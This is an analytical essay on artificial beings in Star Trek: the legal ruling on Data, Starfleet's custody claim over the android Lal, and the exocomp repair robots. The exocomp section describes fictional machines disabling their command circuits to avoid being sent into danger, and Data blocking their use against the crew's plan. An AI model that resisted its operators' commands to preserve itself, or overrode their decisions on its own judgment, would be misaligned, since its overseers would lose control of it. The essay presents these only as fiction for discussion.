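# Artificial life in Star Trek, from Lal and the exocomps to the ban on synthetics

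## Starfleet, the Federation and the ruling on Data

Star Trek is an American science-fiction franchise that Gene Roddenberry began as a television series in the 1960s. Its best-known stories about artificial beings come from two later series, *Star Trek: The Next Generation* (1987–1994) and *Star Trek: Picard*, which began in 2020. In *The Next Generation*, the android Data serves as a Starfleet officer on a starship, and a judge rules that he may refuse to let a scientist take him apart. In *Picard*, set about three decades later, the Federation, the government he served, has outlawed beings like him.

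### The Federation and Starfleet

That government is the United Federation of Planets, an interstellar union that includes Earth. *To Boldly Imagine New Legal Worlds* (Matamoros Pineda, 2026) explains that a planet must have a single government able to represent its whole population before it can join. Earth qualifies through United Earth, the world state its people formed after a third world war. Poverty has largely disappeared, and most Federation citizens on screen work because they want to.

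Starfleet is the Federation's exploratory and military service. It runs the starships, trains officers at an academy, and has its own regulations and legal officers. Its first general order, the Prime Directive, forbids crews to interfere with civilisations less developed than the Federation. Matamoros Pineda objects that Starfleet alone decides which civilisations count as developed, mainly by their technology, and so controls the classification that is supposed to restrain it. The essay is about alien peoples, not machines, but the objection also applies to Data's case, in which a Starfleet officer, sitting as judge, decides whether Data, a fellow officer, is Starfleet's property.

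### Canon, story dates and air dates

Fans and writers call what the series and films show "canon". Licensed novels and comics are not canon, and the makers of later series can contradict them freely. Fan reference sites such as Memory Alpha mostly record what happens on screen, but they also fill gaps with inferences, which are not canon even when they are reasonable.

"The Measure of a Man", the episode about Data's rights, first aired on 13 February 1989. It opens on stardate 42523.7 in Starfleet's calendar, and Memory Alpha places it in 2365. Fans get that year by counting from the previous season's last episode, in which a character gives the date as 2364, and treating each season as roughly a year.

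In the story, the Federation bans synthetic beings in 2385, twenty years after Data's case. Viewers learned of the ban only in 2020, thirty-one years after the case aired, so earlier critics were judging a Federation with no such ban in its history. DeCandido (2011), in *Star Trek: The Next Generation Rewatch*, called "The Measure of a Man" one of the franchise's finest hours and faulted only the courtroom procedure. Den of Geek's *Star Trek: Why Does the Federation Seem to Want Slaves?*, published after the ban appeared on screen, treats the episode as the start of a pattern of exploitation.

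### Data and the dispute over him

Data is an android built by the cyberneticist Noonien Soong. He has a positronic brain, an artificial brain that other scientists in 2365 cannot reproduce. He is a lieutenant commander and the second officer of the starship *Enterprise* under Captain Jean-Luc Picard, and Starfleet has decorated him several times, including for valour. Nobody in the dispute denies that he is a machine. Picard had called him one a year earlier, adding that humans are just a different kind of machine, an electrochemical one.

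Bruce Maddox, a Starfleet cyberneticist, wants to dismantle Data, learn how his brain works and build many more like him. Data judges the procedure too risky and refuses. When Starfleet transfers him to Maddox's command anyway, Data resigns, but Maddox argues that he is Starfleet's property and cannot resign. Phillipa Louvois, the judge advocate general (the senior legal officer) at a nearby starbase, at first agrees with Maddox, citing the Acts of Cumberland, which are older than the Federation and class artificial intelligences as property. Picard demands a hearing. Louvois has no staff, so she makes Picard argue for Data and orders his first officer, William Riker, to argue against him, warning that she will rule for Maddox at once if Riker holds back. After the hearing she reverses her decision.

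### What Louvois decides

Memory Alpha reproduces Louvois's closing speech, in which she says: "Is Data a machine? Yes. Is he the property of Starfleet? No." She then turns to whether Data has a soul, a question she thinks everyone has been avoiding. She does not know whether he has one, or whether she does, but she must give him "the freedom to explore that question himself". In practice, as DeCandido summarises it, Data has the right to choose, and he immediately uses it to decline Maddox's procedure.

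The question Louvois asks and answers is only about Starfleet, but retellings tend to broaden her ruling. In the official StarTrek.com synopsis, which TrekCore reproduces, she declares that nobody owns Data and that he may make his own decisions about his life. That is a fair account of the spirit of the scene.

TV Tropes, a fan wiki, points out that Louvois calls Data "it" at the start of the speech and "he" by the time she reaches the question of property. The change tells viewers something about her state of mind but is not part of her order. The wiki also argues that she probably does not mean "soul" literally, since later seasons portray a society that no longer believes in the supernatural. On this reading, the word stands for whatever people think they have and machines lack.

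### Guinan's warning

Picard nearly loses. During a recess he goes to Guinan, who runs the ship's bar, and she asks him to consider the androids that Maddox hopes to build. Maddox has talked of putting a Data on every Starfleet ship to act as the crew's hands and eyes in dangerous situations. Guinan says that many worlds have had disposable creatures to do the work nobody else would do. With an army of Datas, nobody would have to think about their welfare or feelings, and the result would be "whole generations of disposable people". Picard says that she is describing slavery and that "property" has been a comfortable euphemism for it. Back in court he gets Maddox to admit that he would make hundreds or thousands of androids. Picard argues that so many would be a race, and that others would judge the Federation by how it treated them.

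Melinda Snodgrass, who wrote the script and had practised law, intended the parallel with slavery. The M0vie Blog's *Star Trek: The Next Generation – The Measure of a Man* (2014) reports her saying that she wanted to set the Dred Scott case in space. In that 1857 case, the United States Supreme Court refused to hear an enslaved man's claim to freedom on the ground that Black Americans could not be citizens. Snodgrass also recalled that Roddenberry objected to her script. He told her that the 24th century had no lawyers because it did not need them, and that Data would be delighted to be dissected. She did not know whether the producers overruled him or persuaded him. The needs of one script did much to shape the Federation's courts, which helps explain why their powers are vague.

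Brownhill argues in *Disassemble, DEAD! Measure of a Man Revisited* that Guinan's warning persuades Louvois, who rules for Data precisely to avoid a future of android slaves. Louvois's speech offers some support for this, since she says she is trying to speak to the future. But she does not mention slavery in it, or any android other than Data, so Brownhill's claim that she accepted Guinan's argument is a plausible inference.

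### Ruling, rule and statute

How far Louvois's decision reaches beyond Data depends on the ordinary legal difference between a ruling, a rule and a statute. A judge's ruling settles one dispute between particular parties, but other judges may draw a general rule from it and apply it to everyone in the same position, so a decision about one person can come to protect a class. A legislature can write a statute in general terms without any dispute, and it applies to anyone who fits the description.

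| | Who makes it | Whom it covers | How it can change | Example from the episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling | A judge in one case | The parties to that case | A higher court, or the same judge, reverses it | Data may refuse Maddox's procedure |
| Rule | Judges, reasoning from earlier rulings | Everyone in the same position | A later court narrows or rejects it | The protection Picard seeks for all later androids |
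| Statute | A legislature | Everyone its wording describes | The legislature amends or repeals it | The Acts of Cumberland |

It is uncertain whether the ruling on Data set a general rule. Brownhill gives the real example of *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an English case on damages for breach of contract that American law students still read. It became binding in an American jurisdiction only when a court there adopted its reasoning.

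Louvois's reasoning can be read in several ways, and a later Federation judge who wanted to follow her would have to choose one. The narrowest reading is that Starfleet cannot own someone it has commissioned as an officer, which would protect Data and almost nobody else. A broader one is that a being who meets most of the tests for sentience is not property. The broadest is that a being gets the benefit of the doubt when nobody can tell whether it has an inner life. This reading would cover many machines, and it is probably the closest to what she says, since the reason she gives is her own ignorance.

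An opposing lawyer could also give the judge reasons to put little weight on Louvois's decision. Brownhill argues that Louvois had no jurisdiction, because a military lawyer has authority only over matters fit for a military tribunal and nobody had accused Data of breaching regulations. DeCandido notes that neither side gets to cross-examine the other's witness and that Riker never makes a closing argument. Virginia Law Weekly's *The Very Intelligent Legal Minds of Star Trek*, a humorous piece by law students, adds that Louvois and Data's advocate have a romantic history.

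### What the ruling leaves undecided

Under questioning, Maddox defines sentience as intelligence, self-awareness and consciousness. Picard shows that Data has the first two, then asks what Data would be if he had the third "in even the smallest degree". Nobody in the room can answer. Louvois calls such questions matters for saints and philosophers and says she is not competent to decide them. Data's freedom therefore rests on doubt about what he is, not on a finding that he is sentient, although characters later talk as if the matter were settled. In "Prototype", a 1996 episode of *Star Trek: Voyager*, the engineer B'Elanna Torres describes Data as the one sentient artificial lifeform in Federation society, but no court on screen has ruled that he is sentient.

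Louvois's ruling names only Data, although Picard asks her to think of Data "and all who come after him". When Starfleet claims custody of Lal, the android whom Data builds as his daughter in "The Offspring" (1990), Picard and Data have to argue the point again, which suggests that the ruling had not plainly established a rule for androids. Torres's remarks suggest that the wider society drew no general rule from the case either. She says that Data is treated like any human, but in the same conversation she calls the Federation's robots servants, "in a manner of speaking", because they are not sentient. The ruling does not clearly benefit holograms. In the *Voyager* episode "Author, Author" (2001), a Federation tribunal gives a starship's holographic doctor an author's rights over his own novel but, as Den of Geek points out, stops short of recognising him as a full person.

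The ruling may not cover a being outside Starfleet. Louvois rejected Maddox's claim that Starfleet owned Data. Data had applied to Starfleet Academy, and a committee had admitted him with only Maddox voting against. By 2365 he held a rank and several medals. A later judge could cite any of these facts to treat his case as special. None of them would apply to a machine that belongs to a civilian inventor or a research institute. If Brownhill is right about jurisdiction, a Starfleet legal officer would also have no authority over a civilian's property.

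**Could a legislature override the ruling?** Louvois's first decision rested on the Acts of Cumberland. In her closing speech she does not explain why the Acts no longer control the case, and the sources disagree about what they are. The name suggests legislation, but the official synopsis calls them a twenty-first-century precedent. The law students remark that they are "somehow binding" on a Federation that did not exist when they came into force. Brownhill thinks they could only have been persuasive authority.

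The missing explanation matters because it would show whether a new law could undo the ruling. Louvois may have decided that the Acts did not bind her, or that they did not describe a being like Data. In either case, the Federation could override her ruling by passing a law that bound her and covered such beings. She may instead have thought that he was protected by a higher guarantee of liberty, which an ordinary statute could not remove, but she cites no such guarantee.

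In DeCandido's licensed novel *Articles of the Federation*, written before his review, the Federation Council considers the fate of B-4, another Soong android, and an older Maddox defends B-4's right not to be dismantled. The novel is not canon, so it does not establish what powers the Council has on screen. Louvois's 2365 ruling would not clearly prevent a general ban like the one of 2385.

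## Lal and the custody claim in "The Offspring"

In "The Offspring", an episode of *The Next Generation* that aired on 12 March 1990 and is set in 2366, Data builds a second android, Lal, and calls her his daughter. Starfleet sends an admiral to take her to a research institute. Louvois had ruled about a year earlier that Starfleet did not own Data, and this was the first time her ruling mattered to anyone else.

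### How Data builds Lal

After a cybernetics conference, Data spends his free time for two weeks in a locked laboratory. At the conference he learned of a new "submicron matrix transfer" technique, which he realized he could use to lay down complex pathways in an artificial brain. In effect, he copies from his own positronic brain into a new one. The chief engineer, Geordi La Forge, remarks that nobody has managed this since Soong made Data. The android Data unveils has a featureless body with no sex or species, and it calls him "father".

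Data names the android Lal, which is Hindi for "beloved", and lets her choose her appearance. She considers several thousand possibilities, narrows them to four, including a Klingon male and a blue-skinned Andorian female, and settles on a human woman. Further transfers from Data's brain improve her coordination and reasoning, but most of her education is ordinary and rather awkward. She lasts only a short time at the ship's school, where the work is too easy for her and the other children are afraid of her. Data then has her work in the ship's bar under Guinan so that she can learn by watching people. There she says "I've", a contraction Data has never mastered, which is an early sign that she is more than a copy of him. Neither he nor Guinan can explain it.

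Data tells Captain Picard that most species have an instinct to perpetuate themselves. He believes that he is the last of his kind and that nothing like him would remain if he were destroyed. According to Memory Alpha, he is mistaken without knowing it, because his brother Lore survives and later stories reveal other Soong androids. Data does not always treat Lal as a person. When she asks what her purpose is and why she is needed instead of someone else, he tells her that such questions show she is becoming sentient. She keeps asking, and he switches her off mid-sentence.

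### From invention to child

Picard is dismayed that Data told nobody. Data replies that he has not seen anyone else aboard consult the captain about having children. Picard then tells the ship's counsellor, Deanna Troi, to discourage people from thinking of the android as a child, because it is "an invention, albeit an extraordinary one". He cannot see how a five-foot machine with the strength of ten men could be anybody's child. He also expects trouble once Starfleet finds out. Troi asks why biology rather than technology should decide the matter, and reminds him that he has never been a parent.

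Picard contradicts himself almost at once. When Data, who had not expected objections, offers to deactivate Lal, Picard angrily replies that Data cannot turn her on and off like a machine. He says Data has created a new life, which is a grave responsibility, and Data asks whether that describes becoming a parent. If Picard really thought of Lal as an invention, the offer to deactivate her should not have troubled him.

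Several critics see prejudice in Picard's first reaction. Britt (2025), in *How One Star Trek Tearjerker Created Some Tricky Canon*, takes it as a sign that Picard still does not quite consider Data an equal, even after defending him in court. The M0vie Blog similarly argues that Picard would be less uneasy with a human or Klingon child, but finds that he has steadily improved since the first season, when he let another officer publicly question Data's reliability.

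Picard's first defence of Lal, over a communications link to the admiral, is cautious. He says that to the admiral Lal is a new android, but to Data she is his child, and he admits that neither of them may find it easy to see her that way. In *Parental Androids*, a linguistic study of androids as carers in three television series, Franceschi and Romanzi (2023) point out how often the speakers tie a claim about Lal to somebody's point of view, with phrases such as "to you" and "to Data". Here Picard defends Data's right to regard Lal as a child, without yet claiming that she is one. By the end he has dropped the qualification and speaks of a man and his child.

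### Admiral Haftel's case

Admiral Haftel of Starfleet Research wants to move Lal, without Data, to the planet Galor IV, where the Daystrom Institute, a leading centre for computer science and cybernetics, has an annex. In a 2012 review of the episode, DeCandido called Haftel a "straw bad guy". The actor's stiff performance may encourage that view, but the character's arguments are better than that label suggests.

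Haftel's main argument is that if something goes wrong in Lal's development, the damage "might be irreparable", because only Soong and Data have ever made a working android of this type, and Data has only just learned how. He also thinks that she may be the next great step in artificial intelligence, and that such work needs controlled procedures in "effective isolation", which a starship cannot offer. He finds it absurd that someone who can do sixty trillion calculations a second is serving drinks.

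Data made Lal so that his kind would survive if he did not. Haftel replies that it is therefore unwise to keep the only two such androids on one ship, particularly one that goes into combat.

He also doubts that Data is competent to raise her. Shapiro's essay, also called *The Offspring*, gives the fullest account of this argument. Data hasn't mastered human customs himself, so he is badly placed to judge what Lal learns from watching strangers flirt in a bar, and she may imitate him instead of humans. In Shapiro's version, Haftel also warns of a disaster like the one involving the M-5, a dangerous computer from the original 1960s series. Neither Memory Alpha's long summary nor DeCandido's review includes that comparison, so Shapiro probably added it.

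These are arguments about guardianship. A court deciding where a human child should live would consider evidence that the only parent was a novice, that no doctor understood the child's condition and that the family home came under fire. But Haftel represents an interested party, since Starfleet wants to study Lal and also proposes to judge what is good for her. Soon after Haftel arrives, Picard concludes that the admiral has come to justify an opinion he already holds. Haftel's plan would also separate Lal from Data, the one person who knows how she works, even though Haftel fears an error that nobody could repair.

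### What Data, Picard and Lal reply

Data at first misses the seriousness of the request and says that Lal can learn from his experiences and mistakes. He then realises that the admiral is questioning his ability as a parent, and asks whether Haftel has children. When Picard says he believes so, Data wonders how much experience Haftel had when the first one was born. This is a good answer to the charge of inexperience, since every parent begins as a novice and nobody removes first children for that reason. It is a weaker answer to the worry about repair, because human parents can draw on a long record of how children develop and what makes them ill, and Data has no such record for Lal.

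Later, when Haftel asks him to give Lal up voluntarily, Data refuses. He says he made her hoping she would enter Starfleet Academy, because he wanted to give something back to Starfleet, but that handing her over would violate everything he has learned about human parenting. He argues that it is his duty, not Starfleet's, to guide her to maturity, and that nobody can relieve him of it.

Picard first offers a compromise, asking for time and patience and arguing that Data and Lal must stay together during the formative stage of her development. After that, Data will be "delighted to deliver her to Starfleet Research". This accepts that the institute will eventually have Lal and disputes only the date, though nobody has asked Lal. When Haftel rejects the offer and speaks of irreparable damage, Picard replies that separation itself would cause such damage. Franceschi and Romanzi note that Haftel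 says damage "might" follow, while Picard says it "will". Picard sounds surer, though he has no more evidence about android development than Haftel does.

Lal speaks for herself in a single interview. She asks whether she has done something wrong. Haftel tells her there is only so much she can learn on a starship, and she agrees and says she will move once she has learned it. He says this is not the conclusion he had in mind. When he speaks of his respect for Data, she says he does not talk about her father with respect. Picard then asks what she wants, and she says she wishes to stay.

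Lal has followed Haftel's reasoning, accepted his premise and found that it does not support moving her now, but Haftel hears only hostility. In Shapiro's account, he calls her attitude adversarial, thinks she should be more selective in voicing her thoughts, and believes that Data's will controls her. He could defend the last point, because Lal is about two weeks old and has learned nearly everything from Data. A judge would be wary of a small child's stated preference for the parent who had taught her. But Haftel has no way to test whether her wish is her own, so no answer could have counted in her favour.

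### Sentience without liberty

A year earlier, the dispute had been over whether Data was sentient, and Maddox's claim to him depended on the answer being no. In a transcript that Entropia posted in *Data and the nature of sentience*, a physics forum thread, Maddox tells the court that Data is not sentient because he is "a piece of outstanding engineering and programming".

Haftel does not base his case on denying that Lal is sentient. When he dismisses the idea of breaking up a family as a sentimental attitude towards androids, Picard tells him that Data and Lal are living, sentient beings, and Haftel moves on to Lal's importance for research. In their last confrontation Picard tells him, "You acknowledge their sentience, but ignore their personal liberties and freedom." Franceschi and Romanzi describe Haftel as declaring that the two androids are sophisticated machines and nothing more,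 but he does not say so in any of the lines they transcribe. His remark about sentiment shows contempt for the family tie, but he could hold that view and still accept that Lal has a mind.

In 1989 Picard could hope to win by raising a doubt about whether Data was conscious. After the concession in "The Offspring", the same doubt gains him nothing, because Haftel's case holds even if Lal is fully conscious. Starfleet gives orders to conscious officers every day. The question is whether sentience limits what Starfleet may order done with someone.

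### Have android rights "been defined"?

Picard believes the question already has an answer. "Their rights and privileges in our society have been defined," he tells Haftel. "I helped define them." Franceschi and Romanzi notice that the first sentence leaves out who defined the rights, while the second names Picard as one of those who did, which lends him authority. Louvois made the ruling, and it decided one dispute about one android, in which Picard argued for the winning side. His "their" extends it to androids in general.

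Retellings strengthen the claim further. Memory Alpha reports Picard as saying that androids' rights and sentience are "well-defined in Federation law". Picard mentions society, not law, and Louvois had expressly declined to decide whether Data was sentient. DeCandido is more accurate in saying that Picard had established android rights "within Starfleet". He is answering viewers who complained that the episode made no sense because Picard had already won the point. He writes that passing a law is only a first step, as formerly enslaved people discovered in the United States after the Civil War. The comparison explains Haftel's manner well, but it depends on the earlier decision having covered Lal, which is far from clear.

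On the narrowest reading, the ruling protects only Starfleet's own officers. That excludes Lal, since Data only hopes that she will someday attend the Academy. She probably qualifies under the broader readings, because she asks about her own existence without prompting. Even so, that would not settle who should look after her, since courts decide who brings up human children, who are not property either.

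Data was an experienced officer when Louvois let him choose for himself, and nobody suggested that he was too immature. Lal was sentient but very young, so her case needed rules on who speaks for her and when she may start to speak for herself. The 1989 hearing had produced neither. Britt says that the answer to whether Data has basic rights was yes in the earlier episode and "maybe not" in this one. It might be fairer to say that nobody had yet considered the rights of a parent or a child.

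Haftel also avoids the old dispute over ownership. He does not claim to own Lal, and he gives the decisive order to Data, who must obey orders as a serving officer. Jones's *The Legal Standing of New Life*, a post on the official *Star Trek* site by a student who helped teach a course on the series, describes the 1989 case as being about whether Data could legally refuse orders. That order concerned his own dismantling. Louvois's decision did not free him from all other orders, and Data does not try to use it. He had resigned in 1989 to escape a transfer, but in DeCandido's account of "The Offspring" he moves to comply as soon as the request becomes an order, and Picard has to stop him.

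Picard tells Data to disregard the order and says that men of good conscience sometimes cannot obey blindly. "Order a man to turn his child over to the state?" he asks, and says it will not happen while he is Data's captain. He offers to take the matter to the highest level of Starfleet. His speech is brave, but he appeals to conscience and a future hearing. If the rights had been as well defined as he claimed, he could have cited the ruling and told Haftel that the order was unlawful.

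### Lal's death

Starfleet never hears the appeal because Lal malfunctions. After her interview she goes to Troi, who can sense emotions and is startled to feel fear coming from her. Neither Data nor Lal was supposed to be capable of it. Lal then walks to the laboratory, as Data had programmed her to do if she malfunctioned. Troi's call interrupts an argument between Picard and Haftel. Data diagnoses a cascade failure, in which the pathways of Lal's brain collapse one after another, and Haftel asks to help him.

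Data and Haftel work for hours. Haftel comes out near tears and says that whenever they repaired one pathway, another failed, and that Data's hands moved faster than he could see. He calls Data remarkable for refusing to give up. Lal tells Data that she loves him and that, since he cannot feel it, she will feel it for both of them. After she dies, Data transfers her memories into his own brain. Decades later in the story, they pass from him to another android.

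Haftel and Picard were each partly right. Haftel had said that Lal's mind was fragile and that a failure might be beyond repair, and it was. Picard had said that taking her from Data would do irreparable harm, and the mere prospect of it brought on the fear that began her collapse. It is less clear whether she would have survived had Haftel stayed away. Her unexplained use of contractions suggests that her brain was already departing from Data's design, and Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, a philosophy paper that opens with this episode, attributes her death simply to a design fault. Christopher L. Bennett, commenting under DeCandido's review, recalls an android in the original series who also died in her first emotional crisis, and guesses that Soong left emotions out of Data to avoid this kind of failure.

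Haftel leaves with a different opinion of Data, but on screen he does not change the procedures under which he came, withdraw the order, or concede that Starfleet had no right to give it. Nobody has to decide whether Picard could overrule him or whether Lal's wish should have prevailed, so her case sets no legal precedent for anyone who later builds another android.

The series had practical reasons to avoid deciding the custody claim. Britt argues that the custody fight was never the real source of tension, because in 1990 there was no chance that the producers would let Data keep a daughter for the rest of the show. Michael A. Burstein, another commenter on DeCandido's review, realised on first viewing that Lal had to die, because otherwise the actress would have had to join the cast and Data would have been able to build more androids.

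### Echevarria, Piller and Snodgrass

"The Offspring" began as an unsolicited script by René Echevarria, who had never written for the series. According to Memory Alpha, his first version made the ship's computer Lal's mother, and she argued with Data about how to raise Lal. The plot also involved a computer virus and the Ferengi, an alien race of traders. Michael Piller, who ran the writing staff, admired the script but had a rule that episodes should be about the regular cast. He said this one was "barely about our people" because it followed the new android. He wanted it to be about how Data copes with being a parent, especially when outsiders threaten the child.

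The production was also behind schedule and over budget, and Echevarria recalled Piller's relief at a story set entirely on the ship, with one guest star and almost no special effects. They might shoot it in seven days, or even six, instead of the usual eight. Echevarria had two weeks to write a draft. It disappointed the staff, and Piller and Melinda Snodgrass took over the rewriting about five days before shooting.

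Snodgrass thought the new story repeated her own "The Measure of a Man". She called it "fairly obvious and tired and stupid", said she had not wanted to do it, and saw no need to return to the subject so soon. She rewrote it completely anyway, and Piller then rewrote it again. Her complaint is fair about Picard's speeches, since he again defends an android against a Starfleet scientist. But the earlier episode concerned only an adult's control over himself. Doux Reviews (2015) raises the possibility that Maddox would have made a better antagonist than an unknown admiral. His return would have made the repetition more obvious, but it would also have shown whether losing in court had changed him.

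Piller's change of focus affects the argument about rights. Eruditorum Press' *Reproductive futurism* partly disagrees with him, arguing that the series was at its best when it helped guest characters grow and solve their own problems. In the finished episode, Lal's wishes take up one scene, and Picard's great speech about a man and his child is much more about what Starfleet may do to Data as a father than about what it may do to Lal. Someone who cared only about her freedom might have asked what would happen if she wanted to go to Galor IV and Data forbade it.

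### Parenthood and the state

Danaher treats Lal as a nearly perfect example of what he calls artificial offspring, made by a being who is himself artificial. He thinks viewers sympathise with Data for the wrong reason, because he wants something so human, when they should want to be more like him and make artificial successors of their own. He argues that our lives have meaning partly because others will live on after us, and that sturdy artificial beings might be more likely to do so than our biological descendants. Data gives Picard much the same reason for making Lal. Lal is a poor example of that sturdiness, since she dies at two weeks old.

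Danaher also says that a being can be someone's offspring without being like a child, because it need not depend on a parent or grow up. Troi had told Picard that Data created an offspring, which suggests a child, but on Danaher's terms that does not follow. Lal counts as a child because she is learning, she is frightened, and she relies on Data. Her dependence also gives Data a better claim to keep her than the fact that he built her, since Haftel could answer that inventors often have to give up their inventions.

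Franceschi and Romanzi reach a similar view through care theory, a branch of moral philosophy that starts from relationships between people who give and receive care. In the version they use, a caring relationship exists when the person receiving care recognises it, whatever outsiders think. Lal calls Data "father" from her first scene, so the relationship meets that test before Picard or Haftel has formed an opinion. They compare the crew's defence of Data with arguments made for same-sex parents around 1990, and Haftel's confidence with the majority opinion at the time about what a real family was.

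The comparison is awkward given what happened during production. In the script, Guinan began an explanation to Lal with a man and a woman in love. Whoopi Goldberg, who played Guinan, refused to say this and changed it to two people. Richard Arnold, a research assistant on the series, recalled that the crew also planned to put a same-sex couple holding hands in the background, but that someone telephoned the production office and a producer came down to stop it.

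Critics mostly side with Picard against the state. The M0vie Blog sees his stand as proof that the series had improved since its first season, when it rarely questioned the Federation. The review argues that Picard upholds Federation values because he thinks they are right, and so he can refuse an order that violates them. Franceschi and Romanzi look more closely at how Haftel justifies himself. He presents removal as good for Lal, and they compare this to governments taking Indigenous children from their families in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Officials there also claimed to be protecting the children and described the mothers as unfit. The resemblance is strongest in the interview, where Haftel tells Lal that Starfleet only wants to broaden her experience.

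They also suggest a political motive, that the authorities in all three series they study want to stop androids from forming independent communities. That fits *Battlestar Galactica*, in which humans are at war with their machines, better than it fits Haftel, who shows no fear of an android community and values Lal as a technological advance. Shapiro thinks Picard worries that Starfleet's researchers will learn from Lal how to mass-produce sentient androids for Starfleet's use. This is close to the plan Maddox described in court, and Haftel's acknowledgement that Lal is sentient does not rule it out.

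## The exocomps and Data's refusal in "The Quality of Life"

Unlike Lal, who could tell Admiral Haftel what she wanted, the exocomps in "The Quality of Life" cannot speak. This episode of *The Next Generation* aired on 16 November 1992 and takes place in 2369. Exocomps are faceless, floating repair robots about the size of a medium-sized dog. The scientist who built them regards them as tools, but Data comes to believe that they are alive. He blocks an attempt to send them to their destruction, although Picard and La Forge may die as a result.

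### An abandoned repair

The scientist, Dr. Farallon, is building a particle fountain, an experimental mining system, on a space station above the planet Tyrus VIIa. She is behind schedule, and the *Enterprise* has come to evaluate the project for Starfleet. While La Forge is visiting the station, a power grid fails. Belt writes in *'The Quality of Life'*, an essay on the official *Star Trek* site, that shutting down the core would mean losing four months of work. Farallon sends in an exocomp instead, and it fixes the fault within moments.

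Farallon adapted the exocomp from a common industrial servo mechanism. It carries a small replicator that makes whatever tool a job requires, and it learns unfamiliar tasks by adding new circuits to its own brain (Lynch, 1992). Picard gives Farallon 48 hours to finish the fountain with the exocomps' help, and assigns Data to assist her.

Farallon sends an exocomp into an access tunnel to seal a plasma conduit. It comes out with the job unfinished and ignores every command to go back. Feedback from the machine makes Farallon drop her handheld control, and moments later the conduit explodes.

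Engineers on the *Enterprise* find that the exocomp has burned out the circuits that receive commands and grown a mass of new pathways that do not help it do its work. Farallon has seen this before and considers such a unit useless until she wipes its memory and starts again. La Forge jokes that it got out as if it had known what was coming. Data takes the remark seriously, examines the machine in his quarters and discovers that it had repaired its command circuits about two hours after burning them out.

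Data concludes that the exocomp disabled itself so that nobody could send it back into danger, and restored itself once it was safe. The timing fits, but the incident could also be explained without assuming that the exocomp wanted to survive. The shutdown could have been automatic, like a circuit breaker cutting out when the current is dangerous. Exocomps are built to repair things, so a damaged one might well repair itself, and the work might simply take two hours.

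TV Tropes' *Star Trek The Next Generation S6E9 The Quality Of Life* infers from Farallon's earlier experience that exocomps become sentient quickly and without anyone intending it. If this is true and Data is right, Farallon's usual remedy has already erased some sentient exocomps, though she believed she was clearing a fault.

### Crusher's definition of life

Data asks the ship's doctor, Beverly Crusher, what life is. She answers, roughly as a school textbook would, that life enables plants and animals to consume food, get energy from it, grow, adapt to their surroundings and reproduce. Data asks about fire, which consumes, grows and spreads. Crusher answers that fire is a chemical reaction, and says the same of growing crystals, which also meet part of her definition. Data points out that he does not meet all of it himself. She calls him an exception and admits that people have argued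 over the definition for thousands of years.

The definition seems too broad, since it could include fire and crystals, and too narrow, since it could exclude Data. Neither point is evidence that an exocomp is alive. The conversation removes the easy objection that exocomps cannot be alive because they do not eat or breed, but it leaves Data without any test that they could pass. He still goes straight to Farallon and tells her to stop using them because he believes they are alive.

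TrekToday's *Retro Review* complains that Data talks to Crusher for two minutes and comes away certain about a question that philosophers and theologians have never settled. The complaint about his confidence is fair, but his reason for asking may have been more personal, since he also wants to know how he came to life. He tells Crusher that he was once only a collection of parts in Soong's laboratory, and asks, "What was it that endowed me with life?"

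Several reviewers think Data asked about the wrong thing. DeCandido, who rated the episode three out of ten, points out that a virus is alive too, and asks whether Data will lock Crusher out of her own computers whenever she tries to cure someone. He thinks the issue should have been sentience, as it was in 1989. After debating the same point with a friend, Lynch decided that the crew already had evidence that the exocomps were intelligent, and that nobody was entitled to exploit them if they were also alive.

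Maddox's test from Data's hearing, which requires intelligence, self-awareness and consciousness, clarifies what was missing. Exocomps learn and solve new problems, so they have a good claim to intelligence. If the first one did escape the explosion on purpose, it had some awareness of its own situation. The episode shows nothing about consciousness beyond what a viewer might infer from the other two. But nobody had proved that Data was conscious either when Louvois ruled in his favor.

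### Farallon's objection and Picard's reply

Picard calls a meeting, and Farallon arrives annoyed at the interruption. She accuses the crew of anthropomorphising, which Troi notes is an odd charge to make against Data. In Memory Alpha's record of the dialogue, Farallon says that she respects Data and has "nothing but the utmost respect and admiration" for Soong, but that Soong meant to create an artificial lifeform and she meant to create tools. "There is a big difference between Data and a tool," she says. Data replies that there is a big difference between her and a virus, but both are alive.

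Farallon has conceded something that Maddox denied four years earlier in the story, when he called Data a piece of engineering. Lynch and his friend were struck by how far the argument had moved. Her objection still depends on the weak premise that a maker's intention settles what a thing is. Intentions are useful evidence about a simple machine like a hammer, which does only what its maker planned, but much poorer evidence about one that rewires itself in response to experience, as Farallon designed the exocomps to do.

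The charge of anthropomorphising is stronger. People attribute minds to things on thin evidence, and the best protection against this is to look for evidence that does not depend on anyone's sympathies. The charge matters less here than it would with an android, since the exocomps do not look or talk like people. Lynch takes the episode to be about this difference, and asks what happens, after Data's victory, to a machine that might be alive but does not look human. In the story, only Data notices that the exocomps might be alive. One commenter on the Jammer's Reviews page for *The Quality of Life* wonders how much of the crew's acceptance of Data depends on his walking and talking like a man.

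But Data has a bias of his own. He tells Crusher that he is alone in the universe, so he has a reason to hope that the exocomps are like him. DeCandido objects that the line leaves out both Data's brother, Lore, and Lal, who had died only three years before.

Picard tells Farallon that the crew must examine whether the exocomps are lifeforms "if the possibility exists, no matter how slight". TV Tropes describes this as an echo of his speech at Data's hearing, where he said that Starfleet exists to seek out new life. The principle is easy to accept because it only requires the crew to run a test. It doesn't cover how to treat an exocomp while the answer is unknown, or what risks to take for its sake if the test is inconclusive.

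### The staged emergency

La Forge sets up the experiment. An exocomp goes into one of the ship's service tunnels to make a repair, and while it works he feeds it signals of a plasma failure like the one on the station. If it has a survival instinct, it should abandon the repair and leave. It stays and finishes the repair. Farallon says this proves her right, and Picard evidently agrees, though he tells Data that the idea was worth testing.

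One trial proves little, because an exocomp might value its survival and still fail to notice the signal, or notice it and judge it false. Data repeats the test many times, and the exocomp stays every time. He admits to Crusher that he may have been too eager to find another artificial lifeform. Their conversation distracts him, and this time he does not call the exocomp back. It returns by itself, carrying a tool that the repair does not need. The exocomp had worked out that there was no danger and had made the tool on its own initiative to shut off the false alarm.

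This is the best evidence Data gets. The exocomp distinguished a real emergency from an imitation meant to fool it, and did something nobody had told it to do. It is still less than he needs, because finding and fixing a faulty alarm is a repair machine's job, and an extremely good one with no inner life might do the same. A different commenter on Jammer's Reviews, who likes the episode, points out that the exocomp did not fail the test but did not necessarily pass it either. Only real danger would show whether it would save itself, and Data thinks it would be wrong to put it in real danger.

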